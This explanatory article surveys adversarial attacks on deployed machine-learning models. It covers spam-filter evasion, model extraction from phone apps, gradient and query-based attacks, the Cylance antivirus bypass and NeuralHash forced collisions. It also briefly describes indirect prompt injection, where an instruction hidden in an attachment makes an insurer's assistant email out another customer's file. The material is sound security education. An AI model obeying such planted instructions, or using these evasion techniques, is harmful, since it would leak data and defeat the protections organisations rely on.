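# Adversarial attacks that turn an organisation's own AI models against it

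## What it means to use an organisation's own model against it

Organisations use machine-learning models to filter mail, screen payments and catch malicious software, and more recently to answer customers and handle documents. An attacker can sometimes use such a model to attack the organisation that relies on it. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source spam filter POPFile, gave an early demonstration at the 2004 MIT Spam Conference, using one learning filter to find words that would get spam past another.

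POPFile learns from a user's own mail which words tend to appear in spam and which in legitimate messages. Spammers were already padding their messages with innocent words to confuse such filters. Paul Graham, the programmer whose essay made the method popular, argued in December 2002 that they would struggle because the words that really count as innocent are the names of a person's friends and the terms of their trade, which differ for every recipient and which spammers have no way to learn. Half of the 2004 demonstration supported his argument. Adding random words got only 0.04% of the modified spam delivered, according to Graham-Cumming's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006).

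For the other half, he let the spammer learn which messages arrived. Each message carried random words and a web bug, a remote image that loads when the recipient opens the mail. Whenever a message got through, he trained a second filter on its words. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam through. The decisions of the user's filter had revealed the private vocabulary it held, which Graham thought was out of reach.

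Graham-Cumming himself called the attack impractical. Sending ten thousand messages is a lot of effort for one inbox, and the attack fails if the mail program refuses to load remote images. His mailing-list post *spam classification breaker* (2004) also describes an easier way to find words. He looked at the uncommon words that appeared near his email address in public, and his filter treated about 40% of them purely as signs of legitimate mail. Using these words also worked, though less well than learning from the filter.

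### Scores, labels and gradients

POPFile is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A classifier of this type gives each input a numerical score, then uses that score to assign a category, called a label. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, describe the score of such a filter as the probability that a message is spam, from 0 (certainly legitimate) to 1 (certainly spam). The threshold is the score at which the label changes. Whoever runs the filter has to choose it, and a lower threshold catches more spam but also loses more legitimate mail.

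A common way to get from words to a score uses the spam probability *p* of each word:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)]

A hypothetical message contains two telling words, with spam probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. Its score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02), or about 0.97, so a filter with a threshold of 0.9 sends it to the spam folder. If the sender adds two words that the filter has seen almost only in legitimate mail, each with a probability of 0.05, the score falls to about 0.09 and the message reaches the inbox with its sales pitch unchanged. The message is now an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed so that a model misjudges it. Getting a model already in use to judge a harmful input harmless is called evasion.

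How fast an attacker finds the right changes depends on what they can see. Each input they send to see the model's answer is called a query. If the answer contains only a label, the attacker learns whether a change was enough to get the label they wanted. If it includes a score, they also learn whether the change brought them closer. The gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each part of the input changes, contains far more information. For a picture of a million pixels, it has a million entries, which together show which way to nudge every pixel at once, without trying them one by one. Computing the gradient directly requires access to the model's internals. This is why attacks are usually divided into white-box attacks, by someone who can inspect those internals, and black-box attacks, by someone who can only send inputs and see answers.

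A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in response. The prompt may contain a question, a document, the operator's standing instructions or all three. An assistant is a language model that can read an organisation's data or use its tools on a user's behalf, for instance to search files, send mail or run code.

### Guide, author and executor

The target model is the deployed model that the attacker uses against the organisation relying on it. It can play three roles, illustrated below with one imaginary insurance company.

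An attacker can use the model as a *guide*, relying on its internals or answers to direct the search. Suppose the insurer pays small claims automatically when a fraud classifier scores them low. A fraudster files a run of modest claims, changes a detail each time, and notes which ones the insurer pays the same day. Once the pattern is clear, the fraudster uses it to file a large claim.

In the *author* role, the model writes the harmful input. The insurer also has a language model that drafts letters and memos from its files. An attacker with a stolen staff login uses it to draft a note to the accounts department, in the finance director's usual style, giving new bank details for a real supplier. If the department acts on the note, the insurer will pay the attacker instead of the supplier.

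The model can be an *executor*, which acts on the harmful input. For example, suppose an assistant reads incoming claims and can send email. A claimant hides an instruction to the assistant in an attachment, and the assistant emails out another customer's file. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an assistant will read so that it follows them.

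One assistant can fill several roles in a single attack, such as when it follows a planted instruction to write to the user's colleagues. Distinguishing the roles is still useful, because a defence against one may do nothing against another. For example, hiding a classifier's scores from outsiders makes it harder for attackers to use the classifier to guide their attacks, but does not stop an assistant from following instructions in a stranger's attachment.

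In all three roles the attacker gets something from the target model that the attack needs, whether knowledge, text or an action. Fooling a model is therefore not enough to count as using it against its owner. Only one of Graham-Cumming's two attacks qualifies. A spammer who adds random words takes nothing from the filter, whereas one who uses the web bug uses the filter to guide the attack. He called the first kind of attack passive and the second active. The difference seems to matter a good deal. In his review of the research up to 2006, random words were ineffective, carefully chosen words worked in some cases, and active attacks were very effective.

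### Neighbouring attacks

Data poisoning corrupts what a model learns. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), place poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage, when the model is already at work. Graham-Cumming tested a poisoning attack as well. He took a filter that retrained itself on every message it judged and flooded it with junk spam, each message containing one random eight-letter word, in order to dilute the evidence against every real spam word. It took 341,700 junk messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spams delivered. The attacker in this case damages the model and learns nothing from it. (The older spam literature uses "Bayesian poisoning" for both sorts of attack, which is confusing. In NIST's terms the 2004 demonstration was black-box evasion.)

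Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to extract passwords or money, often involves a language model that has nothing to do with the victim. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. The catalogue's *Generative AI* entry covers attackers who run an openly available model on their own machines, or rent one from a provider, to write phishing messages or malware. These attacks can work even if the victim doesn't use AI.

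Stealing computing time is also different from using a model against its owner. A thief with a stolen access key can run private jobs on a company's language-model account at the company's expense, but the model's output isn't used against the company. The distinction is less clear for what Vassilev and colleagues call energy-latency attacks, which disrupt a service with inputs that take an unusual amount of computation to process. An attacker who searched for the slowest inputs by measuring the model's response times would be using the model to guide the attack.

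Ordinary software exploits target flaws in the code around a model. A bug in a web server can let an intruder in regardless of which model runs behind it, or whether one does. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies.

### Whose model it is

The word "own" needs some care, since few organisations build the models they depend on.

An attacker can buy the same antivirus product that a company uses and take it apart to find what its model fails to detect. Researchers bypassed the Cylance antivirus product in roughly this way in 2019. The attacker never touches the company's installation, and the company neither built the model nor holds any rights in it. The model is the company's own only in the sense that the company acts on its verdicts, but the attack still works against the company because the attacker's copy gives the same verdicts. If the vendor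 retrains the model often or tunes it for each customer, the attacker's copy is only an approximation and the attack is less reliable. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists this route as "AI-Enabled Product or Service" and adds that a product's logs or metadata may expose details of the model inside.

A hosted language model runs on the provider's computers and may serve thousands of customers. Each customer has its own deployment, which consists of the standing instructions, the files the model can read, the tools it can use and the permissions that go with them. An attacker uses a bank's own model by working through the bank's deployment. Opening a separate account with the same provider and having the model write a phishing email to the bank doesn't count, because the email would be just as good if the bank used a different provider. The case is different if the attacker uses that account to test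 instructions meant for the bank's assistant. Those tests are useful only because the account and the assistant share a model, so the responses in one are a guide to the responses in the other.

MITRE's ATLAS, by contrast, covers language models "present in the victim's environment" and externally hosted ones in the same entry, *Generate Malicious Commands*. Its example is LAMEHUG, malware used by the hacking group APT28, which Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. LAMEHUG used a model on Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models, so it falls outside the subject under the deployment test. MITRE groups the two because in either case the prompts can blend in with normal traffic.

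The hardest case is an attack that uses a substitute model, the attacker's own imitation of the target, trained on the target's answers or on similar data. The attacker can inspect the substitute freely, build adversarial examples on it and send them to the target, hoping that examples made for one model will also fool the other, which is called transfer. Here the organisation's "own" model has to mean the one that the attacker imitates. If the substitute learned from the target's answers, the target served indirectly as a guide. Graham-Cumming's second filter was an early substitute of this kind. If the substitute learned only from similar public data, the organisation's model contributed only its likeness to other models of its type, and it is a stretch to say that the attacker "used" it. The organisation's model does become a guide once the attacker tests the examples on it and adjusts.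 MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer* describes this step, in which an adversary with access to the target can confirm that the attack works and feed the result back into the substitute's training.

### What the standard taxonomies leave out

NIST and MITRE both classify attacks on AI systems, and neither does so by the role that the target model plays.

For predictive models, such as classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks along four dimensions:

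- *Stage*: training or deployment.
- *Goal*: to make the system unavailable, to make it give wrong outputs (an integrity violation), or to extract private information. For generative models, such as language models, they add misuse, which means getting round the restrictions that a developer has placed on harmful uses.
- *Capability*: control over training data, over the labels on that data, over the model itself, over its source code or over the inputs it receives in use, and query access.
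- *Knowledge*: white-box, black-box, or one of the "gray-box" positions in between.

Under this classification, Graham-Cumming's active attack is a deployment-stage integrity violation by an attacker who controls the inputs, can query the model and has black-box knowledge. The classification defines white-box more strictly than common usage does, because it requires full knowledge of the system, including the training data. Someone who has taken apart a purchased antivirus product would therefore probably count as gray-box, even though they can inspect the model's internals.

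These dimensions describe the guide role well, because capability and knowledge together determine how much the model can reveal. They fit the executor role less well, because the NIST index lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, with a further entry for compromising connected resources. The author role has no category of its own. Misuse is the closest category, but a model that drafts a plausible memo about a supplier's bank details may not have broken any restriction. None of the four dimensions records who depends on the model, so a student who fools a public image classifier and a thief who fools a bank's can end up with the same description.

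ATLAS is organised by tactics, meaning what an attacker is trying to achieve, and techniques, meaning how. It changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project with industry, and a move to monthly releases. The technique closest to the guide role is MITRE's *Craft Adversarial Data*, which covers inputs modified to produce the attacker's desired effect in the target model. Its variants include four ways to arrive at such an input:

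- MITRE's *White-Box Optimization*: the attacker has full access to the target model and refines the input on it directly. MITRE considers the resulting examples the most effective.
- MITRE's *Black-Box Optimization*: the attacker works from queries alone. This is generally less effective and takes more queries, possibly through an interface that the victim is monitoring, but it requires much less access.
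- *Black-Box Transfer*: the attacker refines the input on substitutes, which MITRE calls proxy models.
- MITRE's *Manual Modification*: the attacker changes by hand whatever they suspect the model relies on, and proceeds by trial and error.

Other entries in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue cover the executor role. *Indirect*, a form of prompt injection, covers the planted instruction, and *AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers what the assistant then does with its tools, some of which the attacker could not have reached directly. The author role again has no single name. Besides the entry on malicious commands, the nearest is *Spearphishing via Social Engineering LLM*, which covers the use of language models to coax private information out of chosen individuals but does not distinguish the victim's model from the attacker's. Anyone who counts cases by these labels alone therefore cannot separate phishing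 written by an organisation's own model from the much broader category of phishing written by any language model.

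## Attacks by someone who holds the model

A company that puts a model inside a product gives a copy to every buyer, including people who want to defeat the model. Phone apps do this on a large scale because a model on the phone answers faster than one on a server, works without a connection and keeps the user's data on the device. But an attacker can install the app on their own phone, extract the model and study it for as long as they like. The company sees none of this, because every query goes to the attacker's copy.

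### How many models lie open

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, measured how well app developers protect model files. They collected 46,753 Android apps from US and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran a model on the phone. They checked for encryption by measuring how random each model file's contents looked, since encrypted data looks almost like noise. In 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%), the model was not encrypted.

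Encryption gave limited protection. A phone cannot run an encrypted model, so the app has to decrypt it in memory first, and whoever controls the phone can read the memory. Sun and colleagues ran apps with encrypted models and report that they could copy decrypted models from memory in 66% of them. They also report that the 18 different models they extracted appear in 347 apps, or 43% of all apps with protected models. The percentages probably differ because the researchers did not run every protected app. Many developers buy functions such as face recognition from a few specialist suppliers, so each extracted model exposed about 19 apps on average.

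More recent work gives little reason to think things have improved. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, cites a tool that reused the models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. The review also reports that more advanced extraction methods work well in the laboratory but often fail on real apps. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined the models that Apple ships in its operating systems. Of the 1,137 model files they collected, 368 held their learned parameters in readable form, though the test for "readable" was loose for some files. They also compared 22 model files from the iPad's system with the iPhone versions and found every pair identical, so an attack that works on one copy of such a file should work on all of them.

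### From gradient to attack

Suppose a model gives an input x, made up of n features x₁ to xₙ, a score s(x), and a high score means "harmful". The attacker wants to lower the score by adding a change d, without moving any feature by more than a small amount ε. Over short distances the score changes almost in a straight line, with the gradient g as its slopes:

s(x + d) ≈ s(x) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ

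Each term involves only one feature, so the attacker can make each one as low as possible separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is to lower the feature by the full ε. If gᵢ is negative, the best choice is to raise it by ε. Either way the term becomes −ε|gᵢ|, so the whole attack is:

d = −ε × sign(g), which lowers the score by about ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

This is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published in 2015. Their version raises the model's error on the correct label instead of lowering a particular score, so it has a plus sign in place of the minus, but the reasoning is the same. It needs only one gradient calculation, however many features there are.

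A linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the features, shows why this works so well. Its gradient is its list of weights. Suppose it has 1,000 features with an average absolute weight of 0.5, and the attacker moves each feature by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score. The score falls by 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, a drop of 5 can cut the estimated probability that an input is harmful from 92% to 8%. To get the same drop by changing only one feature of average weight, the attacker would have to move it by 10, a thousand times as far.

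If the features are pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, nobody will notice a change of 0.01 in any of them. The total effect on the score is large because every change pushes it the same way. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.5 and the attacker picks the direction of each change at random, the score typically moves by 0.01 × 0.5 × √1,000, or about 0.16, roughly a thirtieth as much. This is one way to explain why random words did so little against Graham-Cumming's spam filter and chosen words did more. The advantage also grows with the number of features. With 100,000 features and the same average weight, moving each feature by 0.0001 shifts the score by 5.

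Neural networks are not linear, so the gradient is reliable only close to where the attacker computed it. Take a toy score of (x − 0.3)² with a single feature that starts at 0 and may move by up to 1. The gradient correctly indicates that x should go up, but a full step to 1 overshoots and raises the score from 0.09 to 0.49. Three steps of 0.1, with a fresh gradient each time, bring it down to 0. The repeated form of the attack works like this:

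next x = clip(x − α × sign(g at x))

Here α is a step size smaller than ε, and "clip" keeps each feature within ε of its original value. This method is called projected gradient descent. Aleksander Madry and colleagues based a defence on it in 2018, and it has become a common test of a model's robustness.

An attacker who has the model file usually still has to convert it before computing gradients. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on phone models, that apps usually ship models in a stripped-down form that can compute answers but not gradients. Researchers have built tools that convert the files automatically. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reports that after one such conversion, projected gradient descent on the rebuilt models succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for black-box techniques. The gap would presumably be narrower with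 stronger black-box attacks, some of which estimate the gradient from the model's answers. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) argues on similar grounds that researchers who test phone models only through imitations underestimate the threat.

Huang and colleagues raise a more basic objection. An adversarial example is useless unless it reaches the victim's model, and on a phone the user usually decides what input the model gets, for instance by pointing the camera. This rules out many attacks on other people's phones. It doesn't protect a bank whose app checks the customer's face, because there the fraudster is the user. It also doesn't help with mail, text messages and downloaded files, which often come from strangers.

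### When the input still has to work

An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph slightly and still have a photograph, but programs are harder to alter. A program's bytes are whole numbers that the computer reads as instructions, so an attacker can't change one by 0.01, and changing the wrong one can stop the program from running. The model also usually works from measurements of the file, such as its size or the functions it calls, rather than from the bytes themselves. The attacker can use the gradient to find which measurements to change, but must then find an edit to the file that changes them and keeps the program working. For some measurements, there may be no such edit.

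This is a serious obstacle for some features, but the linear example suggests a way round it. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 features are free to change. Moving each by 0.01 now shifts the score by just 0.1, but moving each by 0.5 restores the full shift of 5. The attacker can make these larger changes because the limit of 0.01 was there to keep the changes invisible, and nobody looks at a program the way they look at a photograph. The attacker needs a few features that have large weights and don't affect how the program runs.

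Emails and text messages fall somewhere in between. The recipient has to be able to read the message and be taken in by it, but the attacker still has plenty of freedom to vary the wording and any characters that do not show on the screen. Agyemang and colleagues inserted invisible characters into a tiny sample of 20 test messages and changed the label that one of Apple's text-message filters gave to 13 of them. An attacker may not always need an adversarial example, because when the same researchers wrote ten phishing messages and gave them to Apple's filters unaltered, the filters labelled eight or nine of them as "transactional", the category for things like delivery notices. The researchers tested only the labels, not where the phone would have put the messages.

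### The Cylance bypass

Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to detect malware. In July 2019 researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, published a simple way to get most malicious programs past it. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how they found this method without computing a gradient.

They started with the product's detailed logs, which recorded a score for each file. They tried various files and worked out that the scores ran from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless. A slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords, scored −852.

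Next, the researchers reverse-engineered the software. The model came with the product in encrypted form, but they found they could use it without decrypting it. They wrote a small program that called the product's own scoring function, and it gave the Mimikatz copy the same score that the log had shown. They could then score any file without going through the antivirus program itself.

They then traced how the model reached its score. The product described each file by about 7,000 features. One group of features, for example, depended on which of 3,523 date ranges the file's timestamp fell into. Three matrix multiplications turned these numbers into 256, then another 256, then a single score. A separate mechanism could then overrule the score by comparing the file with a list of a few dozen exceptions, which described families of programs that the product should always accept or always block.

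The researchers first considered disguising malware as one of the accepted programs, but gave this up because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them extremely hard to change. They then noticed that many features in the main model depended on the pieces of text inside a file. Text is easy to add to a program without affecting how it runs. However, the researchers could not look up which text to add, because the model stored only hashes, which are fingerprints that do not directly reveal the original words.

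One entry in the list of exceptions had the name of a popular online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had added the entry because the product kept flagging the game by mistake, and had later retrained the main model to classify the game correctly. If so, the model might have learned to treat the game's text as a sign that any file containing it was harmless. They bought the game, extracted the text from its main program and added it to the end of the Mimikatz copy. The copy's score went from −852 to 999. They then cut the addition from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes by checking the game's text against the hashes in the model. They also ran altered programs on machines protected by Cylance, and the product did not stop the programs.

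The bias toward the game made this much worse than an ordinary evasion. An attacker normally has to tailor an adversarial example to one input, but here the same block of text worked on most malicious programs. Once someone had found it, anyone could use it without knowing anything about machine learning. Like the features described above, these text features carried a lot of weight, and the attacker could change them freely.

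Accounts differ on how often the bypass worked. Skylight Cyber reported success with all ten programs on a list of the most common malware for May 2019, and with 88.54% of a larger set of 384 after refining the method. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from the US-sponsored centre that handles software flaws, gives the reported rate as about 85% and the rate in Cylance's internal tests as 50%. The warning does not describe the files Cylance tested, so it is hard to say why the company's rate is so much lower. SC Media reported that Cylance also disputed the term "universal bypass".

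The disagreement has little practical importance. An attacker who owns the product can check every altered file before using it, so even a 50% success rate leaves half of their malware ready to send. The CERT Coordination Center concluded that the attack would take little effort whichever figure was right.

Skylight Cyber did not tell Cylance about the problem before publishing, according to Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. Cylance released a patch three days later. The company added checks for tampering, trained the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It declared the flaw fully fixed, but in September Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it could not check the business edition.

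The CERT Coordination Center was also sceptical. It thought that attackers could almost certainly still deceive the model through the remaining features. It based this on experience with other kinds of model, such as face recognition, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes deception harder. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* adds that it was unclear how well the method would work on other products. Cylance's list of exceptions was an unusual design, and without it the researchers would have had to find the right text some other way.

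### NeuralHash and forced matches

An attacker can also use a model to make something harmless look illegal, so that an innocent person gets the blame. The best-known case involves NeuralHash.

In August 2021 Apple announced a system for finding known images of child sexual abuse among photos uploaded to iCloud. The phone would compute a short fingerprint of each photo, called a hash, and compare it with an encrypted database of hashes of known images. Apple's hash function, NeuralHash, produces a perceptual hash, which should stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. In NeuralHash, a neural network turns the picture into 128 numbers. The system then computes 96 weighted sums of those numbers, and the sign of each sum determines one bit of the hash.

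Apple's NeuralHash model was already on its devices. A developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar extracted it from the iPhone's operating system (MacRumors, *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*, 2021), and the researcher Cory Cornelius used that work to build two different images with the same hash. For *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues took a copy from a Mac and tested forced matches on a large scale.

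To force a match, the attacker has to get all 96 sums onto the right side of zero. Write yᵢ for the i-th sum, and let tᵢ be +1 if the target hash has a 1 in that place and −1 if it has a 0. Struppek and colleagues changed the image step by step, using gradients, to reduce this quantity:

(1/96) × [max(0, −y₁t₁) + max(0, −y₂t₂) + … + max(0, −y₉₆t₉₆)]

Only sums on the wrong side add to the total, and they add more the further they are from the right side. When the total reaches zero, the hashes match. A second term in the calculation penalises visible differences from the original picture.

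The researchers used the hashes of 20,580 dog photos as a stand-in for the real database. They took 10,000 other pictures and tried to alter each one so that its hash matched the closest dog hash. This worked for 90.81% of them, after an average of 1,190 steps. Most of the altered pictures had some patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to see. Evasion was far easier, because changing one bit of the hash is enough to break an exact match. It worked on all 10,000 pictures and took about five steps.

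It is less clear how well evasion works without the model. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found NeuralHash notably robust against black-box evasion, but Struppek and colleagues found that just mirroring a picture changed 29% of the bits in its hash.

To frame someone, an attacker would send them altered pictures and hope that they ended up in the victim's iCloud library. Spreading the same pictures widely could overwhelm the people who check the alarms. The attacker would first need hashes that are really in the database, which Apple encrypted. Struppek and colleagues point out that someone who already had such illegal material could compute hashes from it and would probably find some that are in the database. A government or organisation with access to the database would not need to do this.

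Apple had prepared for forced matches. According to Apple (2021), its servers could not examine any match until an account had about 30 of them. The servers would then check reduced copies of the matching images with a second, independent hash, and human reviewers would examine any remaining matches before reporting anyone. Apple chose 30 to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion, on the assumption that NeuralHash wrongly matches one image in a million. That calculation covers only accidental matches, and an attacker who can force a match with nine pictures in ten can reach the threshold by sending more pictures.

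Protection therefore depended on the second hash and the reviewers. The second hash stayed on Apple's servers, so an attacker could not compute its gradient, though an image that fooled the first hash might also fool the second. Apple also said that the version Ygvar had extracted was not the final one. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a blog post from the time, argued that the colliding images did not much change the situation. This seems right for false accusations specifically. Struppek and colleagues showed that they could fool the model on the device, but they did not test an altered picture against the second hash or a human reviewer. A system that acted on the device's match alone would have been much more dangerous. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) still lists forced matches as a risk of perceptual hashing and human checking as a remedy.

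### Adversarial training

The main way to make the model itself harder to fool is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to get the attacked inputs right. In each round the developer uses a gradient attack to find a damaging change to each training input, and then adjusts the model's weights to reduce its error on the altered inputs. In symbols, training looks for the weights that minimise the average, over all training inputs, of

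max over all changes d with |dᵢ| ≤ ε of error(x + d, correct label)

In the linear example, the worst change shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training pushes that sum down. If the average absolute weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the same attack moves the score by 1 instead of 5. But many of the weights that shrink belong to features that each carry a little useful information, and losing that information causes the model to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

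*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines how much accuracy models lose through adversarial training. It compares 186 adversarially trained image classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking, with models trained in the ordinary way. RobustBench measures accuracy under attack with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods. The table shows the most robust model on each of three image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000. The limit is the most an attack may change each colour value, as a share of its full range.

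| Images | Limit | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (about 3%) | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 (about 3%) | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (about 1.6%) | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The last column exaggerates how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often differ in design from the robust ones. Bunzel also compared robust and ordinary models of exactly the same design, and found an average loss of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include older and weaker models, so they may overstate what a developer would lose today.

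The gap narrows over the years in Bunzel's results, but the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that balances accuracy and robustness better than nine related methods on CIFAR-100. Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off can ever disappear. Bunzel cites Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, who found it inherent in a theoretical analysis, and later researchers who argue that the two goals can be reconciled.

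Even the best of these results leaves a company that ships its model exposed to attack. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack fools the top model on about one in five of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. Someone who holds the model can try many inputs in private and send only one that works. If each attempt independently had a one-in-five chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 89% of the time.

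Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change the developer trained on, which in these tests was slight changes to pixels. The Cylance bypass made a much larger change, adding 60 kilobytes of text to the end of a file. To defend against it with adversarial training, the developer would have to think of this method before the attacker did and train on files with added text.

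## Attacks guided by the model's answers

A mail filter or fraud model usually runs on a server that outsiders cannot inspect, so an attacker has to work from the model's answers. The attacker alters the input slightly, checks how the answer changes, and uses the difference to choose the next alteration. The number of queries needed depends mainly on what the answers contain. Some services return a score for every label, some return scores for only the most likely labels, and some return only a label.

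### Full scores

The simplest way to measure a gradient is one feature at a time. The attacker notes the score with the feature raised slightly and again with it lowered slightly, then divides the difference in scores by the distance between the two settings. This is very slow for pictures. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 colour values, so a single gradient takes 536,406 queries, and the attacker needs a new gradient after every step.

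Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, nudged every feature at once in random directions instead. Their estimate is:

estimated gradient = [1 / (2nσ)] × Σ [s(x + σuᵢ) − s(x − σuᵢ)] × uᵢ, summed over i = 1 to n

Here, s(x) is the score of input x for the label the attacker cares about, and σ is the size of the nudge. Each uᵢ is a random direction, with one independent random number per feature, drawn with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The estimate takes 2n queries.

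This works because, over short distances, the difference between the two scores, divided by 2σ, is about g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + …, where g is the true gradient and u is the direction. The formula multiplies this sum by u, so the first entry of the estimate is g₁u₁² + g₂u₂u₁ + …. On average u₁² equals 1 and u₂u₁ equals 0, so over many directions the first entry averages about g₁. The same is true of every other entry.

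With few directions, the unwanted terms don't fully cancel, so the estimate is noisy but still useful. In the linear model from the previous section, moving all 1,000 features by 0.01 shifted the score by 5 when the moves followed the exact gradient and by about 0.16 when each feature moved up or down at random. An estimate from 25 random directions, which takes 50 queries, gets the gradient's sign right for about 56% of the features, enough to move the score by about 0.6 in the direction the attacker wants. Measuring every feature separately would give the full shift of 5 but take 2,000 queries, so the 25 random directions shift the score about five times as much per query.

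The attacker can then use the estimate instead of the exact gradient in projected gradient descent. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with 1,000 pictures on a standard ImageNet classifier, using 50 queries for each estimate. They picked a wrong label at random for each picture and tried to make the classifier assign it, without changing any colour value by more than 5% of its range. This worked for 99.2% of the pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries.

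### Top scores only, and the attack on Google Cloud Vision

Commercial services often return scores for only a few labels. An attacker who wants a photo of skiers to get the label "dog" then has no score to raise, because "dog" is not among the labels returned.

Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with a photo of a dog, which the model already labelled correctly, and gradually turning it into the photo of the skiers. The attack alternates between moving the picture as close to the skiers as it can while keeping "dog" on the list, and using the estimated gradient to raise the score for "dog" so that the picture can move closer again.

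When the ImageNet classifier returned only its top label and that label's score, the attack succeeded for 93.6% of pictures, with a median of 49,624 queries. An earlier paper, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), reports an attack on a classifier that returned only its top ten scores out of 1,000. That attack took a mean of 104,342 queries, compared with 24,780 when the classifier returned every score. In both papers, the attack took about four times as many queries when most of the scores were hidden.

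Google Cloud Vision, a public service that labels pictures, was a harder target. It had several thousand labels and no published list of them. Each answer contained a varying number of labels, up to ten, with scores that were not probabilities. Ilyas and colleagues still produced a picture that looked like skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. They allowed each colour value to change by up to 10% of its range.

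The 2017 paper describes a second attack on the service, closer to what someone evading a filter would want. Ilyas and colleagues altered a photo of a rifle to lower the highest score among all labels that meant something like "gun". The service no longer returned the original label for the altered photo.

Both papers show that the method works on Google's commercial service, but each attack is shown on a single picture and neither paper reports how many queries it took. *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2018) gives counts for two other services. The first attack started from a plain grey picture, which Clarifai's food-recognition service labelled "vegetable". After about 5,000 queries, the service labelled the altered picture "apple" with 90% confidence. At the price quoted in the paper, $1.20 per 1,000 queries, this would have cost about $6. An attack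 on Baidu's animal-recognition service took about 3,900 queries to change the label from "non-animal" to "purple heron", though with a score of only 0.04.

These attacks needed few queries partly because the pictures did not have to look like anything. Du and colleagues also worked out the changes for one small patch and repeated it across the picture, which left far fewer values to find. On an ImageNet classifier that returned its full scores, they needed 1,701 queries on average. Such an attack could help someone get past a face-recognition lock without a photo of the owner. It does not help a seller get a photo of a rifle past a marketplace's filter, because buyers still have to see the rifle.

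### Ten yes-or-no answers

When a service returns only labels, an attacker learns something from a small change to an input only if that input is close to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes. Label-only attacks therefore begin by finding that boundary.

Suppose the attacker has one input that the model blocks and another that it accepts, and can mix the two in any proportion. The mixtures form a line, and somewhere along it is a boundary where the model's answer changes. The attacker queries the midpoint. If the model blocks it, there is a boundary in the half nearer the accepted input, and otherwise there is one in the other half. Each further query halves the remaining stretch. After ten queries, the stretch is 1/1,024 of the original line. Testing points in order along the line at that spacing could take more than 1,000 queries.

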